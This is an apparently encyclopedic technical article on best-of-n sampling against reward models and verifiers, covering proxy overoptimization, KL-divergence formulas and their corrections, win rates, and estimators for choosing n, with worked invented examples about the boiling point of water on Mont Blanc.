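# Best-of-n sampling against reward models and verifiers

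## What best-of-n selection is

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The model answers the same prompt n times, a scoring program rates each answer, and the user receives the one with the highest score. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of the method describes it as perhaps the simplest way to optimize a measurable stand-in for quality. The score usually comes from a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an answer, or from a verifier, which checks whether the answer is correct. Both make errors, and the method selects the highest-scoring answer even when its score is wrong.

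### The procedure on one prompt

1. Draw n answers independently from a language model. The model as it stands before any selection is the reference policy ("policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible output a probability).
2. Give each answer a score.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the others.

Given a prompt x and answers y₁ to yₙ, the procedure returns the answer yₖ with the highest score r(x, yₖ). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat the result as a new policy. This policy returns only answers that the reference policy generates, but with different frequencies than the reference policy does. When n = 1, the two policies are the same.

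Suppose the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mont Blanc, and why?" A good answer gives about 84 °C and names the low air pressure as the cause. The four answers below, and their scores, are invented. The procedure uses the proxy score. The true score, between 0 and 1, is what a careful physicist would give.

| Draw | Answer | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
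| 1 | "100 °C, as everywhere." | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| 2 | "Below 100 °C, because the air pressure is lower." | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | "About 84 °C, because the air pressure is lower." | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Three well-organized paragraphs that give 84 °C and name the cold air as the cause | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Best-of-4 returns draw 4, which has a true score of 0.3, although draw 3 has a true score of 0.9. Picking one of the four at random would have given an expected true score of 0.45, so in this batch selection did worse than no selection. With n = 3 it would have returned draw 3. The proxy score of the returned answer can never fall as n grows, because a new draw replaces the current winner only if its proxy score is higher. Here the proxy score runs −0.6, 0.5, 1.1, 1.8 as n goes from 1 to 4. The true score can fall, and runs 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3. Another four draws might have come out the other way, so what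 matters in practice is the average over many prompts and many batches.

### Reward models and verifiers

People can judge answers directly, but having them rate dozens of candidates for every prompt is impractical, so a reward model rates them instead. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built one for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their labellers read a post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. The researchers took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained it on these comparisons. They released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

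For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. In the Mont Blanc example, the difference between draws 4 and 3 is 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67, so the reward model predicts that about two in three labellers would choose draw 4, the long answer with the wrong explanation. The loss would be 0.40 if a labeller chose draw 4 and 1.10 if the labeller chose draw 3. In the second case, a training step on that comparison would push the two scores closer together.

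Statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparison data can identify only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every score in the table would change neither the fit nor the ranking. Best-of-n needs only the ranking. But a score of 1.8 has no meaning by itself, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt give little reason to apply one pass mark to all prompts.

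How well a reward model matches its labellers depends on the material. On news summaries, which were not in its training data, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary with an edit that shortened it, the model scored the improved version higher in 62.6% of cases, while human evaluators preferred it in 76.4%. A bias of this kind is enough to rank draw 4 first.

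A verifier checks only whether a response is correct. It can be a set of unit tests that run a program, a proof checker, or another trained model. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier on school arithmetic. They fine-tuned a model briefly on the problems, drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem, and labelled a solution correct if its final number was right. The verifier learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Some solutions were labelled correct even though they reached the right number by flawed reasoning, as draw 4 does.

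Verifiers vary widely in reliability. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class a proof checker as an oracle because any proof it accepts is certain to be correct. They class unit tests and language-model judges as imperfect because these sometimes accept wrong answers. Verifiers can also reject correct answers, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognize only some of the valid answers.

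### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The score used for selection is the proxy reward. To measure how selection affects quality, an experimenter also needs a measure of quality itself, the gold reward. Human judgements are the obvious choice, but an experiment that varies n over a wide range needs a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models of various sizes on the labels. They could then easily compute both rewards for any answer. This type of experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how well the gold model approximates human preferences.

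The worry behind such experiments goes back to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy can track quality closely over ordinary answers but badly among answers picked for their high proxy scores. Overoptimization is the range in which further optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers true quality. If true quality is still rising, even much more slowly than the proxy reward, more optimization still helps and the term doesn't apply. Cobbe and colleagues observed overoptimization with a verifier of 6 billion parameters. The share of problems solved increased up to 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search was more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

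For best-of-n alone, n is enough to measure the amount of optimization. Reinforcement learning has no n, so to compare the two methods researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers is from the reference policy. It is the natural logarithm of an answer's probability under selection divided by its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the selected answers. The KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero if selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

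The post by OpenAI describes a simple case in which someone draws from the reference policy until an answer falls into a chosen set, and keeps that answer. If one draw in ten falls into the set, selection makes each answer in it ten times as probable, and the KL divergence is the logarithm of 10, about 2.3 nats. If one draw in a hundred does, the divergence is 4.6 nats. Under best-of-n, the divergence grows at most roughly as the logarithm of n, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many draws. The usual reason for wanting a small divergence, given by Beirami and colleagues, is that a policy close to the reference policy largely keeps its capabilities. But the KL divergence does not measure whether the answers improved, since selecting the worst of n answers would move the distribution about as far as selecting the best.

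### Ranking a batch and resampling until acceptance

Best-of-n and resampling often go by the same name. In best-of-n, the operator fixes n beforehand, compares the n answers with one another, and always gets one back, even if all of them are bad. In resampling, the operator draws answers one at a time and has a verifier check each on its own, stopping at the first answer the verifier accepts or after k attempts. If the verifier accepts none of them, resampling may return nothing. Stroebl and colleagues also distinguish ranking candidates against each other from accepting or rejecting each one independently.

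If the verifier for the Mont Blanc prompt accepts any answer that contains a temperature between 80 and 88 °C, draws 1 and 2 fail, draw 3 passes, and the procedure stops without generating draw 4. Draw 3 is the best of the four answers. If the long answer had come first, it would also have passed, and the user would have received it after one draw.

The difference matters most when the budget grows. A larger n makes best-of-n more selective, because the returned answer must outscore more candidates and so comes from higher in the range of scores. Raising k in resampling leaves the acceptance standard unchanged and only increases the chance that some answer meets it. For any one prompt, the mix of right and wrong among accepted answers is the same regardless of k, so false positives cap the accuracy of resampling.

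Drawing a batch does not by itself make best-of-n different from resampling. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analyses two ways of choosing from a batch of fixed size: taking the top-scoring answer and picking at random among the accepted answers. A random pick among the accepted answers has the same distribution as the first accepted answer in a sequence of draws, so it behaves like resampling. Best-of-n also behaves like resampling if the verifier gives only 1 or 0, the operator breaks ties at random, and at least one answer passes. When none passes, best-of-n returns a rejected answer, whereas resampling returns no answer.

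Terminology varies between papers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) calls the method "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)", and OpenAI's post lists "reranking" as another name. In statistics, rejection sampling decides on each draw separately, which is closer to resampling, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* treats it as a separate method from best-of-n. Stroebl and colleagues add that some papers use "verifier" for a reward model that only ranks. To tell which procedure a paper used, readers need to check whether the answers were compared with each other and what happened when none was acceptable.

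### Where the optimization takes place

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n can use the same reward model, but at different times. For their main results, Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model's weights so that high-scoring summaries became more probable. After such training, the language model continues to produce that kind of summary even if the reward model is removed. Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged and uses the reward model, as Liu and colleagues put it, as a reranker rather than as a training objective. It uses the predicted rewards every time it selects an output. Removing the scoring step leaves only the reference policy, which is no more likely to produce high-scoring outputs than it was at the start. The optimization is explicit in the sense that the preference for high scores lies in a separate step that an operator can inspect,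 alter or switch off.

An operator can set n separately for each prompt, or store the rejected answers with their scores and compare them with the winner later. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, because an answer must appear among the n draws to be selected. At n = 64, an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million draws will be returned at most 64 times in a million.

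Best-of-n selection needs no training run beyond that of the reward model, but best-of-64 must generate and score 64 answers for every prompt. By comparison, Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, a one-time use of compute. The model that best-of-n samples from may itself already favor high-scoring answers. Nakano and colleagues also drew candidates from a model already trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, so both the model's weights and the selection step favored answers that scored well.

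### History and present use

Generating several candidates and rescoring them is an older idea than large language models. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) credits it to Charniak and Johnson in 2005. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries in 2020, partly to compare ways of scoring them. As the batches grew, selecting by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, stopped improving the summaries sooner and at a lower level than selecting by their reward models did. In October 2021 Cobbe and colleagues reported that ranking 100 solutions with a trained verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering, followed in December. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers from its largest model to an unselected answer from the same model 68% of the time.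 By October 2026 Iyengar was calling sampling many candidates and keeping one a standard way to raise the accuracy of language models and agents. The other large use is filtering training data, where the selected answers become examples for fine-tuning and the preference for high scores ends up in the weights. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ranks this among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. Here too, papers use much the same name for two procedures. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines "rejection sampling fine-tuning" as training on the top-scoring candidates, while *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, uses nearly the same term for drawing four candidates per query and requiring the final answer to reach a fixed threshold.

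## How far selection moves the output distribution

If scores never tie, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy depends only on n, not on the prompt, the language model or the quality of the reward model. An operator can therefore look up the value before sampling any answers. This value overestimates the true divergence when the reference policy often repeats an answer or the scorer often gives different answers the same score.

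### Deriving the formula

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a rank can replace each score. The rank u of an answer is the probability that a fresh draw from the reference policy scores lower. An answer with u = 0.9 scores higher than nine draws in ten. If no two draws tie, the ranks of draws from the reference policy are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so their density is 1.

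The highest of n ranks falls below u only if all n ranks do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The rank of an ordinary draw has density 1, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio, the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers:

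KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log u du

Integration by parts gives −1/n for the last integral, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | log n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

For large n, best-of-n moves the output distribution by almost exactly log n − 1 nats. OpenAI notes that log n is a natural first guess, because best-of-n roughly keeps the top 1/n of the distribution. That guess is one nat too high because the winner often comes from outside the top 1/n, as it does in 36.5% of batches at n = 64. The last row of the table corresponds to about 10 nats, the distance OpenAI's reinforcement learning had typically reached, on tasks such as summarization, before true quality began to fall.

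### Repeated answers and tied scores

For several years researchers treated the formula as exact. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, lists work by Stiennon, Nakano, Gao and their colleagues among the examples. OpenAI's post did include the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. A language model violates this condition because its possible answers are countable and some can be quite likely. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound in this case.

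When outputs are ranked by score on a scale from 0 to 1, an answer with probability 0.2 occupies an interval 0.2 wide. Selection favours the top of that interval over the bottom, but both ends produce the same text, so that part of the shift does not change the output distribution. If different answers have different scores, best-of-n returns a given answer with probability exactly Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the probability that one draw scores no higher than this answer and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

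Beirami and colleagues illustrate the error with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The true KL divergence is log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, because selection can at most double the probability of the better output.

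| n | True KL divergence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 3.17 |

Tied scores have the same effect even if every answer is different. Mroueh showed that the formula remains an upper bound in this case, provided that selection does not change the mix of answers at any given score. Random tie-breaking ensures this. For a verifier that gives only 1 or 0, the exact value is easy to compute. If a share p of draws passes, best-of-n returns a passing answer with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and

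KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1 and n = 16, the KL divergence is 1.42 nats, compared with 1.84 from the formula. For this p, it cannot exceed log 10 (2.30 nats), however large n is.

Beirami and colleagues also show that if scores are distinct and no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. A sharper version replaces δ with the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. This bound equals four times the expected number of matching pairs in a batch, so an operator who almost never sees duplicates can trust the formula.

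A text of 100 tokens (the word pieces that a model generates one at a time) with an average probability of 0.8 each has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. At that level, the error is negligible for any practical n. With δ at one in a million, the bound on the error is 0.008 nats for n = 64 but 2.0 nats for n = 1,000. This bound is cautious, though. In numerical tests on uniform distributions, the formula stayed close to the true value when n was well below the number of possible answers.

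The formula's error grows without limit once n is large enough to find the top-scoring answer almost every time. If that answer has probability ε under the reference policy, the true KL divergence is at most log(1/ε), but the formula keeps rising with log n. For short factual questions, this happens at small n. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B IT, an open model from Google, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula was already loose at n of about 20. They picked these prompts by hand, so the test shows that the problem occurs in a real model, but not how often.

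The formula can only overstate the KL divergence, so published curves that use it to plot win rate or reward against KL can understate how well best-of-n performs at a given KL. The true curve reaches the same win rate at an equal or smaller KL.

### Estimating the divergence from the returned answer

Computing the exact divergence would require the probability and the score of every possible answer. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the probability ε of the returned answer under the reference policy, which is the product of its token probabilities:

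d = (1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

The operator runs best-of-n, computes ε for the winner, substitutes it into the expression for d, and averages d over batches and prompts. When nε is far below 1, the first term dominates and d agrees with the formula. When nε is far above 1, d approaches log(1/ε), the ceiling for a model that returns this one answer almost every time. In the example with two outputs and n = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats, while the true value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64.

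The estimate from a single batch can be far off. In another of their examples, a model has five possible answers. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 1,000, about one batch in ten contains the best answer. Those batches give an estimate of 5.91 nats and the others give 1.39, both far from the true value of 1.82. The average over batches matches the true value, while the formula gives 5.91.

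The estimate never exceeds the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true divergence. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this. The estimator is useful for short answers, prompts with a few dominant answers, and any prompt where duplicates appear in the batch. For long free-form answers, it gives the same value as the formula. It also assumes distinct scores, so the calculation from the pass rate is the right one for a pass-or-fail verifier.

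### The win rate and the limit on any single answer

Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against the reference policy. If we draw n + 1 answers, assign n of them to best-of-n, and keep one as the reference policy's answer, each is equally likely to have the highest score, and best-of-n wins when one of its n answers does. The same ranks give this result, because an answer's win rate is its rank and the average rank of the winner is ∫₀¹ u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1).

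Without repeated answers, the win rate is n/(n + 1), which is 66.7% for n = 2, 80% for n = 4, 94.1% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64. Repeated answers lower the win rate, so n/(n + 1) is an upper bound. In the example with two equally likely outputs, the win rate approaches only 75% as n grows, because half of the comparisons become ties, which each count as half a win. If no answer has a probability above δ, the win rate is at most (n − 1)δ/2 below n/(n + 1).

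This calculation uses the same score to select answers and to judge them. Other judges usually disagree with that score. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers had a win rate of only 68% with human judges, and a rate of 98.5% would have required people to rank answers exactly as the reward model did.

The density ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ has a maximum of n, at u = 1, so selection cannot raise any answer's probability by more than a factor of n. An answer of median rank (u = 0.5) becomes half as likely under best-of-4, and its probability falls to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ of its original value under best-of-64. Only answers ranked above u = n^(−1/(n−1)) become more likely. At n = 64, these are the top 6.4%, and they supply 98.5% of the selected answers.

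The KL divergence barely reflects this one-sidedness because it averages over selected answers, which rarely include the suppressed ones. The reverse divergence, which averages over the reference policy's own answers, is n − 1 − log n. Mroueh lists it among the divergences for which he derives bounds. At n = 64 it is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 for the usual direction. The difference matters to an operator who cares about variety or about answers that the reward model undervalues.

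The factor n also limits which policies best-of-n can imitate. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), the number of samples needed therefore depends on how much less probability the reference policy gives to good answers than the target policy does.

### Reward gained per nat

To judge whether best-of-n uses its divergence well, one needs the best that any method could do. That is the tilted policy, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer y by e^(λr(y)) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A larger λ means a stronger preference for reward. For any policy π, rearranging the definition of KL divergence gives

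λ × (expected reward of π) = KL(π from reference) − KL(π from tilted) + a constant.

If two policies have the same KL divergence from the reference policy, the one closer to the tilted policy has the higher expected reward. The tilted policy therefore has the highest expected reward of any policy at its KL divergence from the reference, and *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that this optimum is unique. By the equation, any other policy with the same KL divergence from the reference falls short by its divergence from the tilted policy divided by λ.

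The comparison is simplest when the reward is an answer's rank, u, because the expected reward is then the win rate. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the curves for both the optimal policy, which weights answers by e^(cu), and best-of-n, which weights them by uⁿ⁻¹. The two curves almost coincide. The gap is largest at n = 2, where their formulas give win rates of 67.6% for the optimum and 66.7% for best-of-n. At n = 4 the win rates are 80.4% and 80.0%, and by n = 16 they differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The calculation assumes that scores are continuous, that no single answer dominates, and that the score used to select an answer also determines whether it wins.

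If rewards are on a numerical scale and the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, tilting shifts the mean score by λ and produces a KL divergence of λ²/2 nats from the reference policy. The tilted policy therefore raises the mean score by √(2·KL). Best-of-n raises it by the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from the tilted policy at the same KL |
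|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n obtains 91 to 94% of the possible gain. Returns diminish as the policy moves further from the reference. The first 0.64 nats of KL divergence raise the average score by about one standard deviation, and the 2.7 nats between n = 64 and n = 1,000 raise it by slightly less. Mroueh shows that if the tails of the reference policy's scores are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no policy can gain more than √(2σ²·KL), whatever algorithm produces it. Only a reference policy with heavier upper tails, which produces exceptional answers more often, would raise this limit. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a similar limit for the true reward.

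Best-of-n can be near-optimal in win rate but far from optimal on another reward scale. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worth 1 point and the rest are worth practically nothing, though their scores still differ slightly. Best-of-16 diverges from the base policy by 1.84 nats and returns a valuable answer 1.6% of the time. Nearly all of that divergence comes from ranking the worthless answers against each other. A tilted policy with the same divergence uses all of it to favor the valuable answers, and returns one 36% of the time. Best-of-n reaches that rate only at n of about 450, or 5.1 nats. Searching for rare proofs or working exploits is closer to this case than to one with normally distributed rewards.

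Several theorems connect best-of-n with the tilted policy on the raw reward scale, but under strong assumptions. Yang and colleagues consider answers of m tokens, where the model draws each token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. They set n = e^(mδ), so n grows exponentially with answer length. As m increases, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy goes to zero. The total divergence could still grow, but more slowly than m. The required n is also far larger than normal. With δ = 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer requires about 22,000 draws.

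*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) removes the least realistic assumption by letting tokens depend on the preceding context. The same limit holds when the reward is a sum of local rewards over neighbouring contexts. The theorem still doesn't cover reward models that score the whole answer at once, as most do.

For a single draw from a continuous distribution, best-of-n and the tilted policy are identical only when the tilting weight e^(λr) matches n·uⁿ⁻¹, which requires the reward to be a constant plus (n − 1)/λ times log u. Such a reward has an upper limit and an exponential tail of bad answers below it. Best-of-n is therefore exactly optimal when the top answers are all about equally good and the bad ones vary a lot, the reverse of the example with rare valuable answers.

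For a finite n and rewards between −M and M, Mroueh bounds the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy by √(2π)·Mλ·(e^(2Mλ) − 1)/√n, where λ is set so that the tilted policy has a KL divergence of log n. This bound grows with n despite the √n in the denominator, because λ must rise with n. The tilted policy's KL divergence is at most 2Mλ for rewards in this range, so e^(2Mλ) must be at least n. The bound therefore gives little support for the claim that the two policies converge.

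The numerical evidence is more encouraging. Yang and colleagues generated random reference distributions and rewards and computed the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy directly. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence stayed at or below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000, and with fewer than 10 outputs it stayed below 0.5 nats. Randomly generated rewards rarely include a few outliers worth far more than everything else, so these tests would not have covered that unfavourable case. Changing the procedure can close some of the remaining gap. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that best-of-Poisson, a variant that randomizes the number of candidates, comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's divergence.

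Resampling until an answer's score reaches a fixed threshold takes fewer draws on average than best-of-n at the same win rate, but produces a larger KL divergence from the reference policy. If a share w of draws reaches the threshold and the number of attempts has no limit, Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. A win rate of 80% requires w = 0.4, which gives a divergence of 0.92 nats and takes 2.5 draws on average. Best-of-4 reaches the same win rate with a divergence of 0.64 nats but always uses four draws. The choice depends on whether drift from the reference policy or computation matters more. Resampling also has a simple unbiased estimator of its KL divergence. If the accepted answer came on attempt M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M = 1.

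### Equal divergence, unequal quality

If best-of-64 selects answers by a checksum of their text, which is unrelated to their quality, the output distribution still moves 3.17 nats from the reference policy, and the selected answers win 98.5% of comparisons judged by checksum. A perfect reward model would produce the same shift and the same win rate when judged by its own scores, but selecting by checksum does not change true quality on average.

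Sriraman and Block measure a reward model's error by how often it misorders two typical answers from the reference policy. When this error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for the true win rate, but a very large n can still lead to overoptimization. The KL divergence rises smoothly over this whole range of n, so it can't be used to detect when overoptimization begins.

Policies can also differ in ways that KL divergence and win rate don't measure. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n, the tilted policy and threshold resampling on a model with only three possible answers. The methods produced quite different distributions, although best-of-n and the tilted policy had nearly the same win rate at each KL divergence.

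Gui and colleagues trained copies of Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, on dialogue and summarization, some to imitate best-of-n and others with two common methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. At similar win rates, the directly trained copies could give answers nearly twice as long as before, while answers from the copies that imitated best-of-n changed much less in length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences.

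## Estimating true quality at each n and choosing n

The KL divergence depends only on n, but true quality does not, so an operator has to measure it. Running best-of-n separately for each n, then labeling the winners and averaging their true scores, wastes answers. Measuring n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 once each takes 127 answers per prompt and gives only one noisy reading at each n. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues instead drew one pool of answers per question and used it for every n.

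### One pool for every n

Draw N answers to a prompt, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest. Sort them by proxy score, from rank 1 (lowest) to rank N (highest), and obtain the true score of each. The estimated true quality of best-of-n is the sum, over ranks i from n to N, of

[C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × (true score at rank i),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

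The pool contains C(N, n) different batches of n answers. The answer at rank i wins a batch if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it, which happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) batches. The formula therefore averages the winner's true score over every possible batch without listing them. Each batch has the same distribution as n fresh draws, so the estimate is unbiased.

Take the four Mont Blanc answers and add a fifth, also invented, with a proxy score of 0.8 and a true score of 0.7.

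| Rank | Proxy score | True score | Weight at n = 2 | Weight at n = 3 | Weight at n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1/10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2/10 | 1/10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 4/10 | 6/10 | 4/5 |

For n = 3, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.52. The estimates for n = 1 to n = 5 are 0.50, 0.59, 0.52, 0.42 and 0.30, so n = 2 is the best choice for this pool. Applying the same weights to the proxy scores gives 0.72, 1.26, 1.49, 1.66 and 1.80.

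*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which applies this estimator to image generators, gives each sample in a tied group the group's average true score. This is equivalent to breaking ties at random. If the scorer is perfect, the formula becomes the usual estimator of coverage, the fraction of problems for which at least one of n answers is correct. The same labels therefore show how much accuracy a better scorer could gain from the same answers.

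### Labels, pool size and variance

The estimator needs a true score for every answer with nonzero weight. With 200 prompts and 256 answers each, that could require up to 51,200 labels, which is easy for an exact-match check but expensive with human judges. Nakano and colleagues instead used a second reward model, trained on a separate split of the data. Its predictions closely matched human preferences up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate quality at large enough n, because selection would eventually favor answers that the second model also overrates.

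An operator interested only in large n can skip many labels. With N = 512 and n = 64, the top 40 answers carry about 99.5% of the weight. Estimating quality at small n requires labels from the whole pool.

The top answer has weight n/N, so the estimate becomes noisier as n approaches N, and at n = N it depends on a single label per prompt. If all labels are equally noisy, an estimate from a pool of 512 is about as precise as a plain average over 15 answers at n = 64, but only 3 answers at n = 256. A pool four times the largest n keeps the top weight at or below one quarter. Adding prompts also reduces the error, and it is the only way to reduce the part that comes from differences between prompts.

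Biased estimators can be less noisy. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares several estimators of the expected maximum of n draws, which here is the proxy curve. One samples batches with replacement, so a batch can contain the same answer twice. It has lower variance but tends to underestimate the maximum. Using it for the true-score curve would understate the effect of selection near n = N and could hide a late decline.

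Quality at n larger than N can't be estimated from a pool of N samples, whichever estimator is used. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the pool. They show that a flaw confined to the top share δ of the score distribution can change accuracy by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For δ = 0.001, this bound is 3.2 percentage points at n = 32 and 63 at n = 1,000.

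### Why the proxy score alone cannot set n

Suppose the two highest-scoring Mont Blanc answers swapped true scores. The proxy scores, and so the proxy curve, would not change. But estimated true quality would rise at every step, from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.90 at n = 5, and the best n would be 5 instead of 2.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show the same problem on GSM8K, a set of school-arithmetic problems from Cobbe and colleagues. They stored 512 answers per problem from each of three small language models and scored them with two reward models, OASST-RM-2.1 and the newer Skywork-Reward-V2. They measured true quality by whether the final answer matched the correct one. With OASST, the average proxy score of the selected answer kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The table gives the percentage-point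 change in accuracy from n = 1 to n = 256 on the 1,319 test problems.

| Reference policy | Selection by OASST | Selection by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

For Qwen with OASST, the best n tested was 1, and every larger n did harm. A value of n that works for one pairing of reference policy and scorer may therefore be harmful for another.

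There is a way to choose n without labels, but it replaces them with assumptions. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the proxy scores. They treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If wrong answers have the more widely spread scores, the highest wrong score eventually catches up with the highest correct score, at roughly

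n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Their rule stops sampling early on this basis. They describe n* as a crossover scale and not as the exact best n.

The formula is very sensitive to the fit. With a difference in means of 1, n* is about 23 if the standard deviations differ by 0.4 and about 259 if they differ by 0.3. The method also fails if a group of persuasive wrong answers forms the higher component, because the fit then labels that group correct. Yano and colleagues report that experiments with real reward-model scores are consistent with their theory, but an operator would still need some labels to check whether the assumptions hold for a new scorer.

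### Estimating quality from one label per prompt

Often an operator has true scores only for answers that users have already seen. A car manufacturer, for example, might have feedback on one answer per question from a voice assistant it bought from another company. Schweisthal and colleagues designed their estimator for this situation. It needs more samples from the reference policy, but not the probabilities the policy assigns to them.

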